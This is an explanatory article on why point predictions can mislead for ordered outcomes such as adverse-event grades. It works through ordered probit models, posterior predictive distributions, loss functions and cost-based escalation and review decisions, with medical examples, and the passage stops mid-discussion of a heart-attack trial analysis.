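# Why a point prediction can mislead: reporting the full predictive distribution for ordered outcomes

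## What is a predictive distribution on an ordered scale?

A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to the possible outcomes for one new case. On an ordered scale, such as disease stages, credit grades or star ratings, it has one probability for each level, and these add up to 1. Many models report only a point prediction, which is a single level or number, usually the most probable level or the average. A doctor who sees only the prediction "severe" for two patients would not know that the model puts almost all the probability on that level for one patient and spreads it across the whole scale for the other.

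### Levels, numbers and distances

Statisticians call a scale ordinal if its levels are ordered but not necessarily equally spaced. The National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025) has an ordinal scale for medical harms that occur during treatment: grade 1 is mild, grade 2 moderate, grade 3 severe, grade 4 life-threatening and grade 5 death. Researchers also build scales for a single trial. One such scale, in *Model-Assisted Bayesian Estimators of Transparent Population Level Summary Measures for Ordinal Outcomes* (2025), runs from no event through low blood oxygen, an emergency visit and hospitalization to death.

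Suppose a model predicts the worst grade of harm a patient will suffer, and it gives the five grades, numbered 1 to 5 from mild upward, the probabilities 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10. The mode, or most probable grade, is mild. The median is the first grade at which the running total of the probabilities reaches one half. The total is 0.40 after mild and 0.65 after moderate, so the median is moderate. The mean is the sum of each grade's number times its probability, which is 2.25. The same distribution gives three different point predictions, and which one is best depends on how serious each kind of error is.

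Unlike the mode and the median, the mean depends on the distances between the numbers assigned to the categories. Computing it with the labels 1 to 5 assumes that the step from mild to moderate is as large as the step from life-threatening to death. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, a review of statistical practice in human-computer interaction research, point out that the labels 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would carry the same ordinal information. With those labels, the same patient's mode is still mild and the median still moderate, but the mean is now 7.65, a little above the label for severe.

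The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed that a statistic suits a scale if it remains valid under every relabelling the scale allows. An ordinal scale allows any relabelling that keeps the order, so the median and the percentiles pass this test and the mean fails it. Stevens conceded, however, that means of ordinal data often lead to useful results and are wrong only to the extent that the steps are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject using Stevens's scale types to choose statistics at all. The dispute continues, but now mainly over scores averaged across many questionnaire items. For a single item with ordered answers, Syiem and Velloso report that researchers largely agree that methods which assume equal distances are inappropriate. A single predicted grade looks much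 more like a single item than like an averaged score.

The steps between grades can be unequal, as they are in the grades used in cancer care for a low platelet count. By count alone, grade 2 runs from 75,000 down to 50,000 platelets per cubic millimetre, grade 3 runs from 50,000 down to 10,000, and grade 4 is anything below 10,000. A patient whose count falls from 45,000 to 15,000 therefore stays in grade 3, while a much smaller fall, from 12,000 to 9,000, moves a patient to grade 4.

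Distances in what the levels mean to people are harder to measure, but stroke researchers have tried. The modified Rankin Scale grades disability after a stroke from 0 (no symptoms) to 5 (severe dependence), with 6 for death. Irie, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-weighted modified rankin scale scores in patients with ischemic stroke*, collected quality-of-life answers for 1,452 Japanese patients and converted them to values where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to death. The averages for levels 0 to 5 were 0.90, 0.85, 0.74, 0.62, 0.41 and 0.28, so the drop from level 3 to level 4 is about four times the drop from 0 to 1. The values also depend on whose preferences are used. When the researchers scored the same answers by the preferences of the Taiwanese public, level 4 came out at −0.04 and level 5 at −0.31, both worse than death. *Health Utility Weighting of the Modified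 Rankin Scale*, a meta-analysis, notes that some individuals may prefer death to level 5, and for them even the order of the scale is wrong. Numbering the levels at equal intervals assumes that they are equally far apart in value, which looks false for this scale.

### From a hidden score to five probabilities

Linear regression, the obvious way to predict a numbered level, fits a straight line to the numbers, and that line can go outside the scale. This happened when Forde (2023), in *Regression Models with Ordered Categorical Outcomes*, tried it on simulated ratings of managers from 1 to 10. That error is easy to see, but Liddell and Kruschke warn in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that an analyst who treats the levels as numbers has no sure way to tell from that analysis alone whether it has gone wrong. They recommend the ordered probit model instead, but the advice has spread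 slowly. In the 94 conference papers that Syiem and Velloso examined, researchers fitted a predictive model to ordinal data 28 times. Thirteen of these models were linear regressions of some kind, and ten came from the cumulative link family, which includes the ordered probit.

Hoff and Basu (2026), in *Extended rank regression for all ordinal data*, trace the model back to McKelvey and Zavoina (1975). The model starts from an unobserved continuous score, which for the cancer patient might be the underlying severity of harm. The score is the sum of a predicted part, μ, which the model computes from what the doctor knows about the patient (age, dose, blood counts), and normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

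Four cutpoints, c₁ < c₂ < c₃ < c₄, then divide the line into five intervals, and the patient's grade is the interval that contains the score. The analyst can estimate the cutpoints from data, so they need not be equally spaced.

What remains is to find the probability of each interval. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The probability that the score falls below cutpoint cₖ is Φ((cₖ − μ)/σ). Subtract from it the probability that the score falls below the next cutpoint down, and the difference is the probability of level k:

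P(level k) = Φ((cₖ − μ)/σ) − Φ((cₖ₋₁ − μ)/σ)

The lower boundary of the lowest level is minus infinity, and the upper boundary of the highest level is plus infinity. If the noise instead follows a logistic distribution, whose tails are somewhat heavier, the model becomes the ordered logit and is otherwise unchanged.

The hidden score has no natural units, so the analyst has to choose a scale for it. *Is the treatment beneficial?* (2026) observes that an analyst can change σ and then undo the effect by adjusting the cutpoints and the coefficients. The resulting versions fit the data equally well. *Ordinal Predicted Variable*, an online companion to a chapter in Kruschke's 2015 textbook, compares two ways of setting the scale. Kruschke fixes the lowest cutpoint at 1.5 and the highest at half a unit below the top level, so that the score is in units of levels. The software package brms sets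 the score's mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, and estimates all the cutpoints. The probabilities are the same either way, because they depend only on how far each cutpoint lies from the predicted score μ, measured in standard deviations of the noise.

A bell-shaped score distribution does not always give bell-shaped probabilities across the levels, because the lowest and highest levels have no outer boundary and each includes a whole tail of the curve. On a seven-level scale with evenly spaced cutpoints, a score with mean 4 and standard deviation 1.5 gives the levels probabilities of 5, 11, 21, 26, 21, 11 and 5 percent. With mean 1 and standard deviation 2.5, the lowest level has a probability of 58 percent.

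### Uncertainty about the parameters

The formula takes μ, σ and the cutpoints as given, but the analyst has to learn them from a limited number of past patients. Bayes' rule describes that learning. Let θ stand for all the unknown parameters together and y for the grades that past patients suffered. Then

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y)

The prior, p(θ), expresses how plausible each setting of the parameters was before we saw the data. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is the probability of the observed grades under that setting. Multiplying the two gives more weight to settings that made the observed grades probable, and dividing by p(y) makes the weights add up to 1. The result, p(θ | y), is the posterior distribution of the parameters.

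*Ordinal Predicted Variable* includes a small example with 100 observations on a seven-level scale and a standard normal score. The lowest cutpoint is estimated at 0.18, with a 95 percent posterior interval from −0.07 to 0.43. The highest is estimated at 2.58, with a much wider interval, from 1.91 to 3.45, because few observations lie at that end. The probability of the top level is about 0.5 percent if the highest cutpoint is 2.58, but 2.8 percent if it is 1.91 and 0.03 percent if it is 3.45. The data give the least information about the rare extreme level, which matters most on a severity scale.

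None of this is yet a prediction. The posterior describes cutpoints and coefficients, and a doctor wants to know about a patient. To get from one to the other, compute the probabilities of the five levels under every setting of the parameters and average them, with the posterior as the weights. For a new outcome ỹ,

p(ỹ | y) = ∫ p(ỹ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

This average is the posterior predictive distribution. The notation omits the new patient's characteristics, which enter through the first factor. *Posterior Predictive Sampling*, a chapter in the user's guide to the statistical programming language Stan, explains how to compute the distribution without solving the integral. The procedure is to draw parameter values from the posterior, draw an outcome from the model with those values, and repeat both steps thousands of times. The share of outcomes at each level approximates that level's probability.

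The two factors under the integral correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty ("relating to chance") comes from p(ỹ | θ) and would remain even if the parameters were known exactly. Epistemic uncertainty ("relating to knowledge") comes from p(θ | y) and arises because the parameters are unknown and the data are finite. Stan's definitions are clear, but much of the machine-learning literature uses the terms less consistently. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, found researchers using "epistemic" for several different mathematical quantities, some based on variance, some on information and some on how densely the training data cover a region. They argue that two terms are too few for all the concepts researchers use them to describe.

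It is easy to report the wrong distribution. With enough data, the posterior of the parameters shrinks towards a single point, but the posterior predictive distribution does not, because patients with the same score can still have different outcomes. Analysts leave out this aleatoric uncertainty when they present a narrow interval around a patient's score as the range of likely outcomes. Another mistake is the plug-in prediction, which treats one best estimate of the parameters as exact. This leaves out the epistemic uncertainty and usually makes the distribution too narrow.

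### The same mean, two distributions

Suppose a patient has an estimated score of 3, the cutpoints are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Grade 3, severe, covers scores from 2.5 to 3.5, which is one standard deviation either side of the estimate. Its plug-in probability is Φ(1) − Φ(−1), or 0.683. Grade 4 covers scores from one to three standard deviations above the estimate and has probability 0.157. Death covers scores more than three standard deviations above the estimate and has probability 0.001.

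Now suppose the score itself is uncertain, perhaps because the patient resembles few of those in the data. Its posterior is normal with mean 3 and variance 3.75, and the cutpoints and noise are unchanged. The integral is simple in this case because the score and the noise are independent and normal, so their variances add to 3.75 + 0.25 = 4 and the total standard deviation is 2. The same formula then gives the probabilities, with 2 in place of 0.5.

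| Level | Plug-in prediction (score taken as exactly 3) | Posterior predictive distribution (score uncertain, variance 3.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, mild | 0.001 | 0.227 |
| 2, moderate | 0.157 | 0.175 |
| 3, severe | 0.683 | 0.197 |
| 4, life-threatening | 0.157 | 0.175 |
| 5, death | 0.001 | 0.227 |

The mean and median are 3 in both distributions. Yet the probability of grade 3 falls from 68 to 20 percent, the probability of grade 4 or worse rises from 16 to 40 percent, and the probability of death rises from about 1 in 740 to more than 1 in 5. The mode changes from grade 3 to a tie between mild and death, which hardly helps.

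The two end levels are the most probable because they collect all the cases that fall past the ends of the scale. Each candidate score, taken alone, gives a narrow distribution. If the true score were 4.8, for instance, death would have a probability of 73 percent, and if it were 1.2, mild would have the same probability. The posterior allows for both scores, and for those between and beyond them, so the predictive distribution is a wide average of many narrow ones centred in different places.

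A variance of 3.75 is large, equivalent to a standard deviation of nearly two levels, but a much smaller variance also matters. If the variance of the score is only 0.25, the same as that of the noise, the probability of grade 3 drops to 52 percent and the probability of death rises from 0.13 to 1.7 percent, almost thirteenfold. As uncertainty about the parameters grows, ignoring it distorts the tails, in relative terms, long before it has much effect on the middle.

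Even the full distribution does not show how much of its spread comes from uncertainty about the score and how much from noise. A patient whose score is known to be exactly 3, with noise of standard deviation 2, has the same five probabilities as the patient in the right-hand column, whose score is uncertain. More data or another test might narrow the prediction a good deal for the uncertain score, but would not help for the known one. To tell these cases apart, a user needs the two factors of the integral separately, because they cannot be recovered from the five probabilities.

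### Distributions from models that are not Bayesian

A model can output a predictive distribution without using Bayes' rule. Bickford Smith and colleagues count deep learning and non-Bayesian ensembles among the methods that produce one. An analyst can also fit the ordered probit or logit by maximum likelihood, which finds the single set of parameter values that makes the observed data most probable. When Forde fitted an ordinal model both with Bayes' rule and by maximum likelihood, the cutpoints matched closely. The methods differ at the prediction step, because maximum likelihood gives only one set of parameter values. A prediction made from that set alone is called a plug-in prediction, and many medical risk calculators make predictions this way.

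An ordinary neural network also gives outputs that can be read as probabilities of the levels. Its last step is usually a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. But these probabilities come from one trained set of weights. *Position* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) cites an earlier finding by van Amersfoort and colleagues that the spread of a softmax output reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty. A network can therefore put 95 percent on "moderate" for a patient unlike anyone in its training data, and the five probabilities won't show that the patient is unusual.

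A common remedy is to train several networks separately and average their probabilities. This ensemble imitates the average over posterior draws and restores some of the missing uncertainty, as long as the networks disagree on inputs where they should be uncertain. If they are all confidently wrong in the same way, their average will be too. Aldomà and colleagues show that the networks may not disagree where they should. They trained five networks to classify photographs of animals and vehicles, then mixed in photographs of house numbers, which belonged to none of the classes. Predictions for the house numbers tended to be more spread out overall, but predictions for many difficult familiar images were just as spread out. The part of the uncertainty that came from disagreement among the networks was not systematically higher for the house numbers than for the familiar images.

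A Bayesian model averages only over the parameter settings that its form allows, so averaging cannot correct an error in the form itself. Hoff and Basu fitted a linear model with constant variance to daily rainfall in Seattle and built intervals that should contain the next day's rainfall 80 percent of the time. The intervals contained it 88 percent of the time overall, but less than 40 percent of the time for the 228 wettest outcomes. Part of that gap arises because any forecast looks worse when judged only on the days that turned out extreme. Hoff and Basu attribute most of it to the constant variance, however, because rainfall varies more when more of it is expected. An ordered probit with a single σ for every patient makes the same kind of assumption. If some patients are more variable than others, averaging over that model's parameters will not correct the spread.

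## How can two predictions agree on the best guess and call for different actions?

Suppose a model's probabilities for a patient's five possible levels are correct, but the patient's record has room for only one level. Statisticians choose it with a loss function, which assigns a penalty to every pair of reported and true levels. The best report has the lowest expected loss, the average penalty weighted by the probabilities. The mode, median and mean are each best under a different loss function. Two patients can share all three and still need different treatment, because the right treatment may depend on the probability of an extreme level.

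### Three loss functions and the points they select

We number the levels 1 to 5 and write pₖ for the probability of level k. The simplest loss function, zero-one loss, gives a penalty of 1 for any wrong level and 0 for the right one. The expected loss of reporting level k is the probability of being wrong, 1 − pₖ, which is smallest for the most probable level, the mode. The mode is therefore the best report for a user who considers a near miss as bad as a large error.

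Absolute error counts the levels between the report and the truth. Let Fₖ be the running total p₁ + … + pₖ, and consider raising the report from k to k + 1. The new report is one level further from every outcome at k or below, which together have probability Fₖ, and one level closer to every outcome above k, which have probability 1 − Fₖ. The expected error therefore changes by

Fₖ − (1 − Fₖ) = 2Fₖ − 1

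This is negative as long as Fₖ is below one half, so raising the report lowers the expected absolute error until it reaches the first level where Fₖ is at least one half, which is the median. Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort (2014) prove the same result in *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods*, and note that absolute error is so common that some researchers call it "the" ordinal regression loss.

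Squared error penalises large misses more heavily. If Y is the true level, μ its mean and a the report, then

E(Y − a)² = Var(Y) + (μ − a)²

The variance doesn't depend on the report a, so the best report is the mean, a = μ. If the report must be one of the levels, the level nearest the mean is best, as Pedregosa and colleagues also show.

The patient from the previous section has grade probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10. Reporting the mode, "mild", gives the lowest error rate, 60 percent. Reporting the median, "moderate", is wrong 75 percent of the time but misses by 1.05 levels on average, compared with 1.25 for "mild" and 1.35 for "severe". The mean, 2.25, has an expected squared error of 1.79, slightly lower than the 1.85 for "moderate".

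All three loss functions treat an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size alike, but a hospital might not want to. If the loss for each level of underestimation is three times the loss for each level of overestimation, then by the same argument the best prediction is the first level at which the running total reaches 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. For this patient that level is severe. An analyst can also combine loss functions. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) studies a loss that grows like squared error for small misses and like absolute error for large ones. This loss selects yet another point.

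How well a point prediction scores can depend on whether the forecaster and the grader have the same loss function in mind. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) compares three forecasters over 100,000 simulated days of a volatile asset price. A statistician knew how the data arose and reported the true mean for each day, an optimist always predicted 5, and a pessimist always predicted 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist had the lowest average absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. The optimist had the lowest average relative error, which is the absolute error divided by the forecast.

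The statistician lost to an uninformed forecaster because the price distribution was heavily skewed. Its median was less than half its mean, and the median minimizes expected absolute error. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who reported the median instead of the mean would have scored 0.86 and beaten everyone. A request for the "best prediction" is therefore ambiguous. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a point forecast should either announce the loss function beforehand or state which summary of the distribution they want.

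The same ambiguity affects models that output a level directly. Pedregosa and colleagues found that training some popular methods for ordinal data in effect minimises zero-one loss, while training others minimises absolute error. Two versions of support vector ordinal regression differ in this way, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, one would output the mode and the other the median. If one outputs "grade 1" and the other "grade 2", a user might think the models differ in their assessment of the patient, when both grades may follow from the same probabilities.

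### Ord-MAP: the median against the mode

Delgado (2025), in *Ord-MAP criterion*, tested how much the choice between the median and the mode matters in practice. Machine-learning software usually reports the most probable class, a rule called MAP ("maximum a posteriori"). For ordered classes, Delgado proposes a rule called Ord-MAP, which reports the first class at which the cumulative probability reaches 0.5. This class is the median, and Delgado proves that reporting it minimises expected absolute error. Pedregosa and colleagues had derived the same rule a decade earlier, so the experiments are the newer part of the work.

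Delgado used five datasets:

- 5,381 answers to a survey question about poverty, on three levels
- 72 wine ratings by nine judges, on five levels
- the severity of coronary artery disease in 294 Hungarian patients, on five levels
- 5,875 voice recordings from 42 people with Parkinson's disease, with two clinical scores that Delgado cut into four, five and six levels
- 2,231 Canadian voters' answers on the importance of religion, on four levels

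Six of the ten prediction tasks come from the Parkinson's data. Delgado fitted four families of models: ordered logit and its relatives, a wider set of cumulative link models, ordinal forests, and small random forests. Delgado then used both rules to turn each model's probabilities into predictions and compared the average absolute errors on held-out data.

In Delgado's summary tables, 147 of the 149 comparisons that were significant at the 10 percent level favoured the median. The two exceptions came from ordinal forests on the wine data, where each test fold holds only seven or eight wines. In many other comparisons, the difference was not significant or the model could not be fitted.

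These counts are weaker evidence than they appear. Six of the ten tasks use the same recordings of the same 42 people, so the wins are far from independent, but Delgado computes the significance of the overall tally as if they were. The ordinal forests also predicted every Parkinson's and every Canadian case correctly, which is hard to believe for a survey answer about religion and may mean that test cases leaked into the training data. The median also had an advantage because Delgado scored both rules by the loss function that the median minimises. If the score had been the share of exactly correct predictions, the mode would have had the advantage in theory. Still, the experiments suggest that ordinary fitted models give probabilities good enough for the theorem to be useful on real data.

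Delgado also ran simulations with three to six classes. Each run fixed a true class, drew random probability distributions over the classes, and compared the errors of the two rules. The median's advantage grew with the distribution's Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread across the classes, and was largest when the true class was near the middle of the scale.

If any level has more than half the probability, it is both the mode and the median, so the two can differ only when the probability is more spread out. Suppose five levels have almost equal probabilities, with level 1 slightly more likely than the others. The mode is level 1, with an expected error of about 2 levels, and the median is level 3, with an expected error of about 1.2. If level 3 is slightly more likely instead, the entropy is the same, but the mode and median are both level 3. High entropy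 therefore makes it possible for the median to have a lower expected error than the mode, but doesn't guarantee it.

The result for central classes is less informative. Delgado fixed the true class first and drew the distributions independently of it, so the simulated probabilities carry no information about the truth. The median of a random distribution tends to fall near the middle of the scale, whereas the mode is equally likely to fall anywhere. The median was therefore bound to do well when the true class was in the middle, and always predicting the middle class would have done even better. When the true class is at either end, the median and the mode have the same expected error by symmetry. Drawing the true class from each simulated distribution would have been a fairer test.

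### Three patients with a mean of 3

A user who has chosen the right point prediction still has only one level to go on. Consider three patients, A, B and C, with these probabilities for levels 1 to 5:

| Case | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
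| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 5 |

All three summaries are 3 for both patients, so none of them can distinguish A from B. But a prediction of 3 is correct 80 percent of the time for A and only 30 percent of the time for B.

The mean of C is a level to which the model gives zero probability. Such a distribution could arise if a patient has one of two conditions, one harmless and the other grave, and no test has yet shown which. The median and mode are hardly better summaries. The cumulative probability reaches exactly one half at level 2, so the median is 2 by the usual convention, but levels 2, 3 and 4 all have the same expected absolute error of 1.9. The two ends of the scale tie for the mode.

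### When to escalate

Suppose a hospital can escalate a patient's care, for instance by moving the patient to a ward with constant monitoring. Escalation carries a loss of 1 unit and, to keep the example simple, always prevents the worst outcome. If the hospital waits and the patient reaches level 5, the loss is 10. The expected loss from waiting is then 10 × p₅, and the hospital should escalate when this exceeds 1, that is, when p₅ is above 0.10.

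Waiting has an expected cost of 0 for A, 2 for B and 4.5 for C, so a hospital that sees the full distributions should wait with A and escalate B and C, for a total expected cost of 2. A hospital that saw only the mean would have to treat all three patients alike, at a total expected cost of 6.5 if it waited or 3 if it escalated.

In case B the hospital escalates because of an outcome with a 20 percent probability, although level 3 is more probable. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, explains why this can be rational. The best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost, and that may mean acting as if a less probable outcome were true. In Elkan's example, a bank must approve or refuse a credit card transaction. Refusing a fraudulent transaction gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent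 transaction loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent of it. With these figures the bank should refuse a $1,000 transaction once the probability of fraud exceeds about 4 percent, even when the transaction is about 96 percent likely to be legitimate. For a $100 transaction the threshold is about 15 percent.

Elkan also warns that people often measure costs from different baselines. In the hospital example, the monitored bed costs the same whether or not the patient would otherwise have reached level 5. Counting an escalation as free when it turns out to have been right would lower the threshold from 1/10 to 1/11. That error is small, but it would be larger if escalation were expensive.

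The figure of 10 for a missed case makes the arithmetic easy, but it is far too low if level 5 is death. A higher figure would not change the decisions for B and C, because B calls for escalation whenever a missed case is more than 5 times as bad as escalation, and C whenever it is more than about 2.2 times as bad. The decision for A is more sensitive, because a real model would rarely give level 5 a probability of exactly zero, and an ordered probit never does. If a missed case is 1,000 times as bad as escalation, the threshold falls to 1 in 1,000, and the hospital should escalate even for the narrow plug-in prediction in the previous section, which gave death a probability of 1 in 740. The decision then depends on a small tail probability that the data may barely determine.

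Symmetry plays no part in the argument. Compare two patients whose predictions lean towards the mild end:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tail | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Long tail | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 2.35 |

The mode and the median are 2 for both patients. With the original costs, waiting has an expected cost of 0 for the patient with the short tail and 1.5 for the patient with the long tail, so escalation is the better choice only for the second. The medians are the same because the running total of probability passes one half at level 2 for both patients, and the median doesn't depend on how the remaining 30 percent is spread across the higher levels. Ord-MAP would therefore report the same level for both.

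The two patients' means differ, but a mean of 2.35 does not reliably show that a patient needs escalation. A patient with probabilities 0.15, 0.35 and 0.50 on the first three levels, and no chance of anything worse, has the same mean and does not need escalation. Rounding the means to the nearest level removes even the difference between the original two patients.

### When to ask for a review

A user who does not need to escalate may still wonder whether to rely on the prediction or ask a specialist to review the case. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the standard rule, which it credits to Chow (1970). The user finds the report with the lowest expected loss, accepts it if that loss is lower than the loss assigned to a review, and asks for the review if it is higher. The rule works for any loss function.

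With absolute error as the loss, acting on "3" has an expected loss of 0.2 for A, 1.1 for B and 1.9 for C. If a review adds a loss of 0.5, the same as being wrong by half a level, the user should accept the prediction for A and send B and C for review. This assumes the specialist always finds the true level. If the specialist also makes mistakes, the loss from a review includes their average error too. B is then worth reviewing if that error is below 0.6 levels, and C if it is below 1.4.

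B and C call for both escalation and review, but patients often need only one of the two. A patient with probabilities 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85 on levels 3, 4 and 5 needs escalation at once, but the prediction "5" has an expected error of only 0.2 and needs no review. A patient with probabilities 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 on levels 1, 2 and 3 needs review but not escalation, because the best report, "2", has an expected error of 0.9 and there is no risk of level 5. Both patients in the skewed pair should go to review, since acting on "2" has an expected error of 0.6 for one and 0.95 for the other, but a specialist who received only the "2" would not know which patient to see first.

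The choice of loss function can also change which predictions look least reliable. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, show that under squared error the best policy is to report the mean and to ask for a review when the variance exceeds the review's cost. Under zero-one loss, the best policy is to report the mode and to ask for a review when the probability of being wrong exceeds the cost. The expected loss of the best report in each case is:

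| Loss function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Absolute error | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Squared error | 0.2 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

C is the least reliable prediction under absolute or squared error. B is the least reliable under zero-one loss, because its most probable level has a probability of only 0.30, compared with 0.45 for either end of the scale in C. With zero-one loss and a review cost of 0.6, the user would send B to a specialist but arbitrarily pick level 1 or level 5 for C. This policy is reckless on a severity scale, because the arbitrary pick has a 45 percent chance of being wrong by four levels, though it might make sense for unordered categories.

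Absolute error treats every step between levels as equal, so if the step from 4 to 5 is much worse than the others, the expected errors of 0.2, 1.1 and 1.9 understate the case for reviewing B and C. A hospital that knows how serious each error is in its own setting can use those values instead of the distances and apply the rule unchanged.

Many organisations cannot measure the burden of a review in the same units as an error. Franc and colleagues instead consider limiting the share of cases that go to review, or setting a target for the average loss on the accepted cases. They prove that the best policy has the same form under either constraint. The user accepts cases with expected loss below a threshold, reviews those above it, and may need to choose at random among cases exactly on it. Suppose cases like A, B and C are equally common. If specialists have time for a third of the cases,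 they should review C, and the accepted predictions will have an average error of 0.65 levels. If the hospital insists on an average of at most 0.5 and wants as few reviews as possible, it should accept every A, review every C and toss a coin for each B.

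## When is a single number enough for a decision?

A user who must choose between two actions, and knows what each would be worth at every level of the scale, needs only one number from a model. Let dₖ be the advantage of acting over waiting if the true level is k. On a five-level scale, the expected advantage of acting is

D = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + p₄d₄ + p₅d₅

The user should act if D is positive and wait if it is negative. Two patients with the same D should get the same decision, however differently their probabilities are spread. The best argument against always reporting a distribution is that the user would have to read five numbers to make a decision that requires only one.

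### The mean, or one tail probability

A modeller rarely knows a user's advantages well enough to report D, but a more familiar number will often do instead. Grouping the terms of D by the steps between neighbouring levels gives

D = d₁ + (d₂ − d₁)P(level ≥ 2) + (d₃ − d₂)P(level ≥ 3) + (d₄ − d₃)P(level ≥ 4) + (d₅ − d₄)P(level ≥ 5)

D weights each tail probability by how much the advantage of acting grows at that step. If the advantage grows by the same amount b at every step, D is d₁ plus b times the sum of the tail probabilities. That sum is the mean minus 1, so the user needs only the mean. If the advantage grows at only one step, the user needs only the tail probability for that step.

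*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with equal steps. A service predicts how a user will rate a film from 1 to 5. Recommending the film is worth the rating minus 3, and not recommending it is worth 0. D is then the mean rating minus 3, so to get the best average result, the service should recommend every film with a mean rating above 3, whether opinion on the film is united or split.

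In the previous section's hospital example, the advantage of escalation changes in a single step, from −1 at levels 1–4 to 9 at level 5. D is therefore 10p₅ − 1, and the hospital needs only p₅ to decide. The mean isn't enough, which is why patients A, B and C could share a mean of 3 and still need different care. On the disability scale for stroke, the steps in quality of life are unequal but none is zero, so neither the mean level nor one tail probability is enough. The expected quality of life under each treatment would be enough.

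A single number can be enough for a decision even when it is inaccurate. Manski (2026) points out in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* that a doctor choosing between two treatments often needs to know only which side of a threshold the patient's risk is on. If the threshold is 0.10, a model that estimates the risk as 0.60 when it is 0.30 makes a large error, but the doctor still chooses the right treatment. An estimate of 0.09 for a true risk of 0.11 is much closer but leads to the wrong treatment. Manski therefore objects to judging medical models by mean squared error, which counts the first error as far worse than the second.

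If the user has to choose now, uncertainty about the estimate does not change the choice. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, give the example of a statistician who must catch a train and can take either of two buses. Based on past journeys, the downtown bus has a 70 percent chance of arriving in time and the crosstown bus 67 percent. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the statistician should still take the downtown bus, because the only alternative to choosing the bus more likely to arrive in time is something like tossing a coin.

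Vickers and colleagues argue that waiting for certainty can do harm. In their hypothetical example, using a model to decide which men need a prostate biopsy would spare 9 in every 100 men a biopsy at a commonly used risk threshold. In a study of 600 patients, the confidence interval for the model's benefit includes values worse than biopsying everyone. The intervals separate at that threshold only with 20,000 patients, and a hospital that waited for a study that large would keep doing needless biopsies.

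### Yes-or-no outcomes

Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, work out the case for a single number when the outcome either happens or does not, such as death within 30 days. Let π be the patient's risk. Treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who would otherwise have had the outcome, and does harm H to a patient who would not. Its expected advantage is Bπ − H(1 − π). Dividing by B gives the net benefit, measured in units of one patient treated who needed it. The net benefit is zero when the risk equals z = H/(H + B), the treatment threshold, and in terms of z it is

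NB(π) = (π − z)/(1 − z)

For the hospital, H is 1 and B is 9, which gives the threshold of 0.10 again.

Net benefit is a straight-line function of risk, so its average over the posterior equals the net benefit at the posterior mean risk. A doctor who wants the highest expected utility should therefore treat if that mean is at least z, however wide the posterior is.

This is an argument against showing the doctor the posterior distribution of the risk, but not against showing the predictive distribution, because the posterior mean of the risk is the posterior predictive probability of the outcome. When there are only two outcomes, that one number gives the whole predictive distribution. With five levels, D is a linear function of all five probabilities, so by the same reasoning a doctor needs the posterior mean of each one. Together, these means make up the posterior predictive distribution.

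### Why the plug-in risk is a different number

Most risk calculators report a plug-in risk instead of the posterior mean. A logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, adds up a patient's characteristics to get the log-odds of the outcome, then converts the log-odds into a risk with an S-shaped curve. Suppose the log-odds are equally likely to be −4 or −2. Their average is −3, which converts to a plug-in risk of 4.7 percent. But the risks at −4 and −2 are 1.8 and 11.9 percent, so the posterior mean is 6.9 percent. If the treatment threshold is 5 percent, using the plug-in risk would wrongly leave the patient untreated.

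The gap is an instance of Jensen's inequality. Where a curve bends upwards, the average of its values is higher than its value at the average. The logistic curve bends upwards for risks below one half and downwards for risks above it, so if the uncertainty about the log-odds is symmetric around the plug-in estimate, averaging moves the risk towards one half.

Sadatsafavi and Riley measured how much this matters with data from GUSTO-I, a trial of emergency treatments for heart attack in which 2,851 of 40,830 patients died within 30 days. They drew 500 samples each of 250, 500 and 1,000 patients and fitted logistic regressions under four priors. They used the remaining patients to compare decisions based on the plug-in risk with those based on the posterior mean, at treatment thresholds of 2, 5 and 10 percent.

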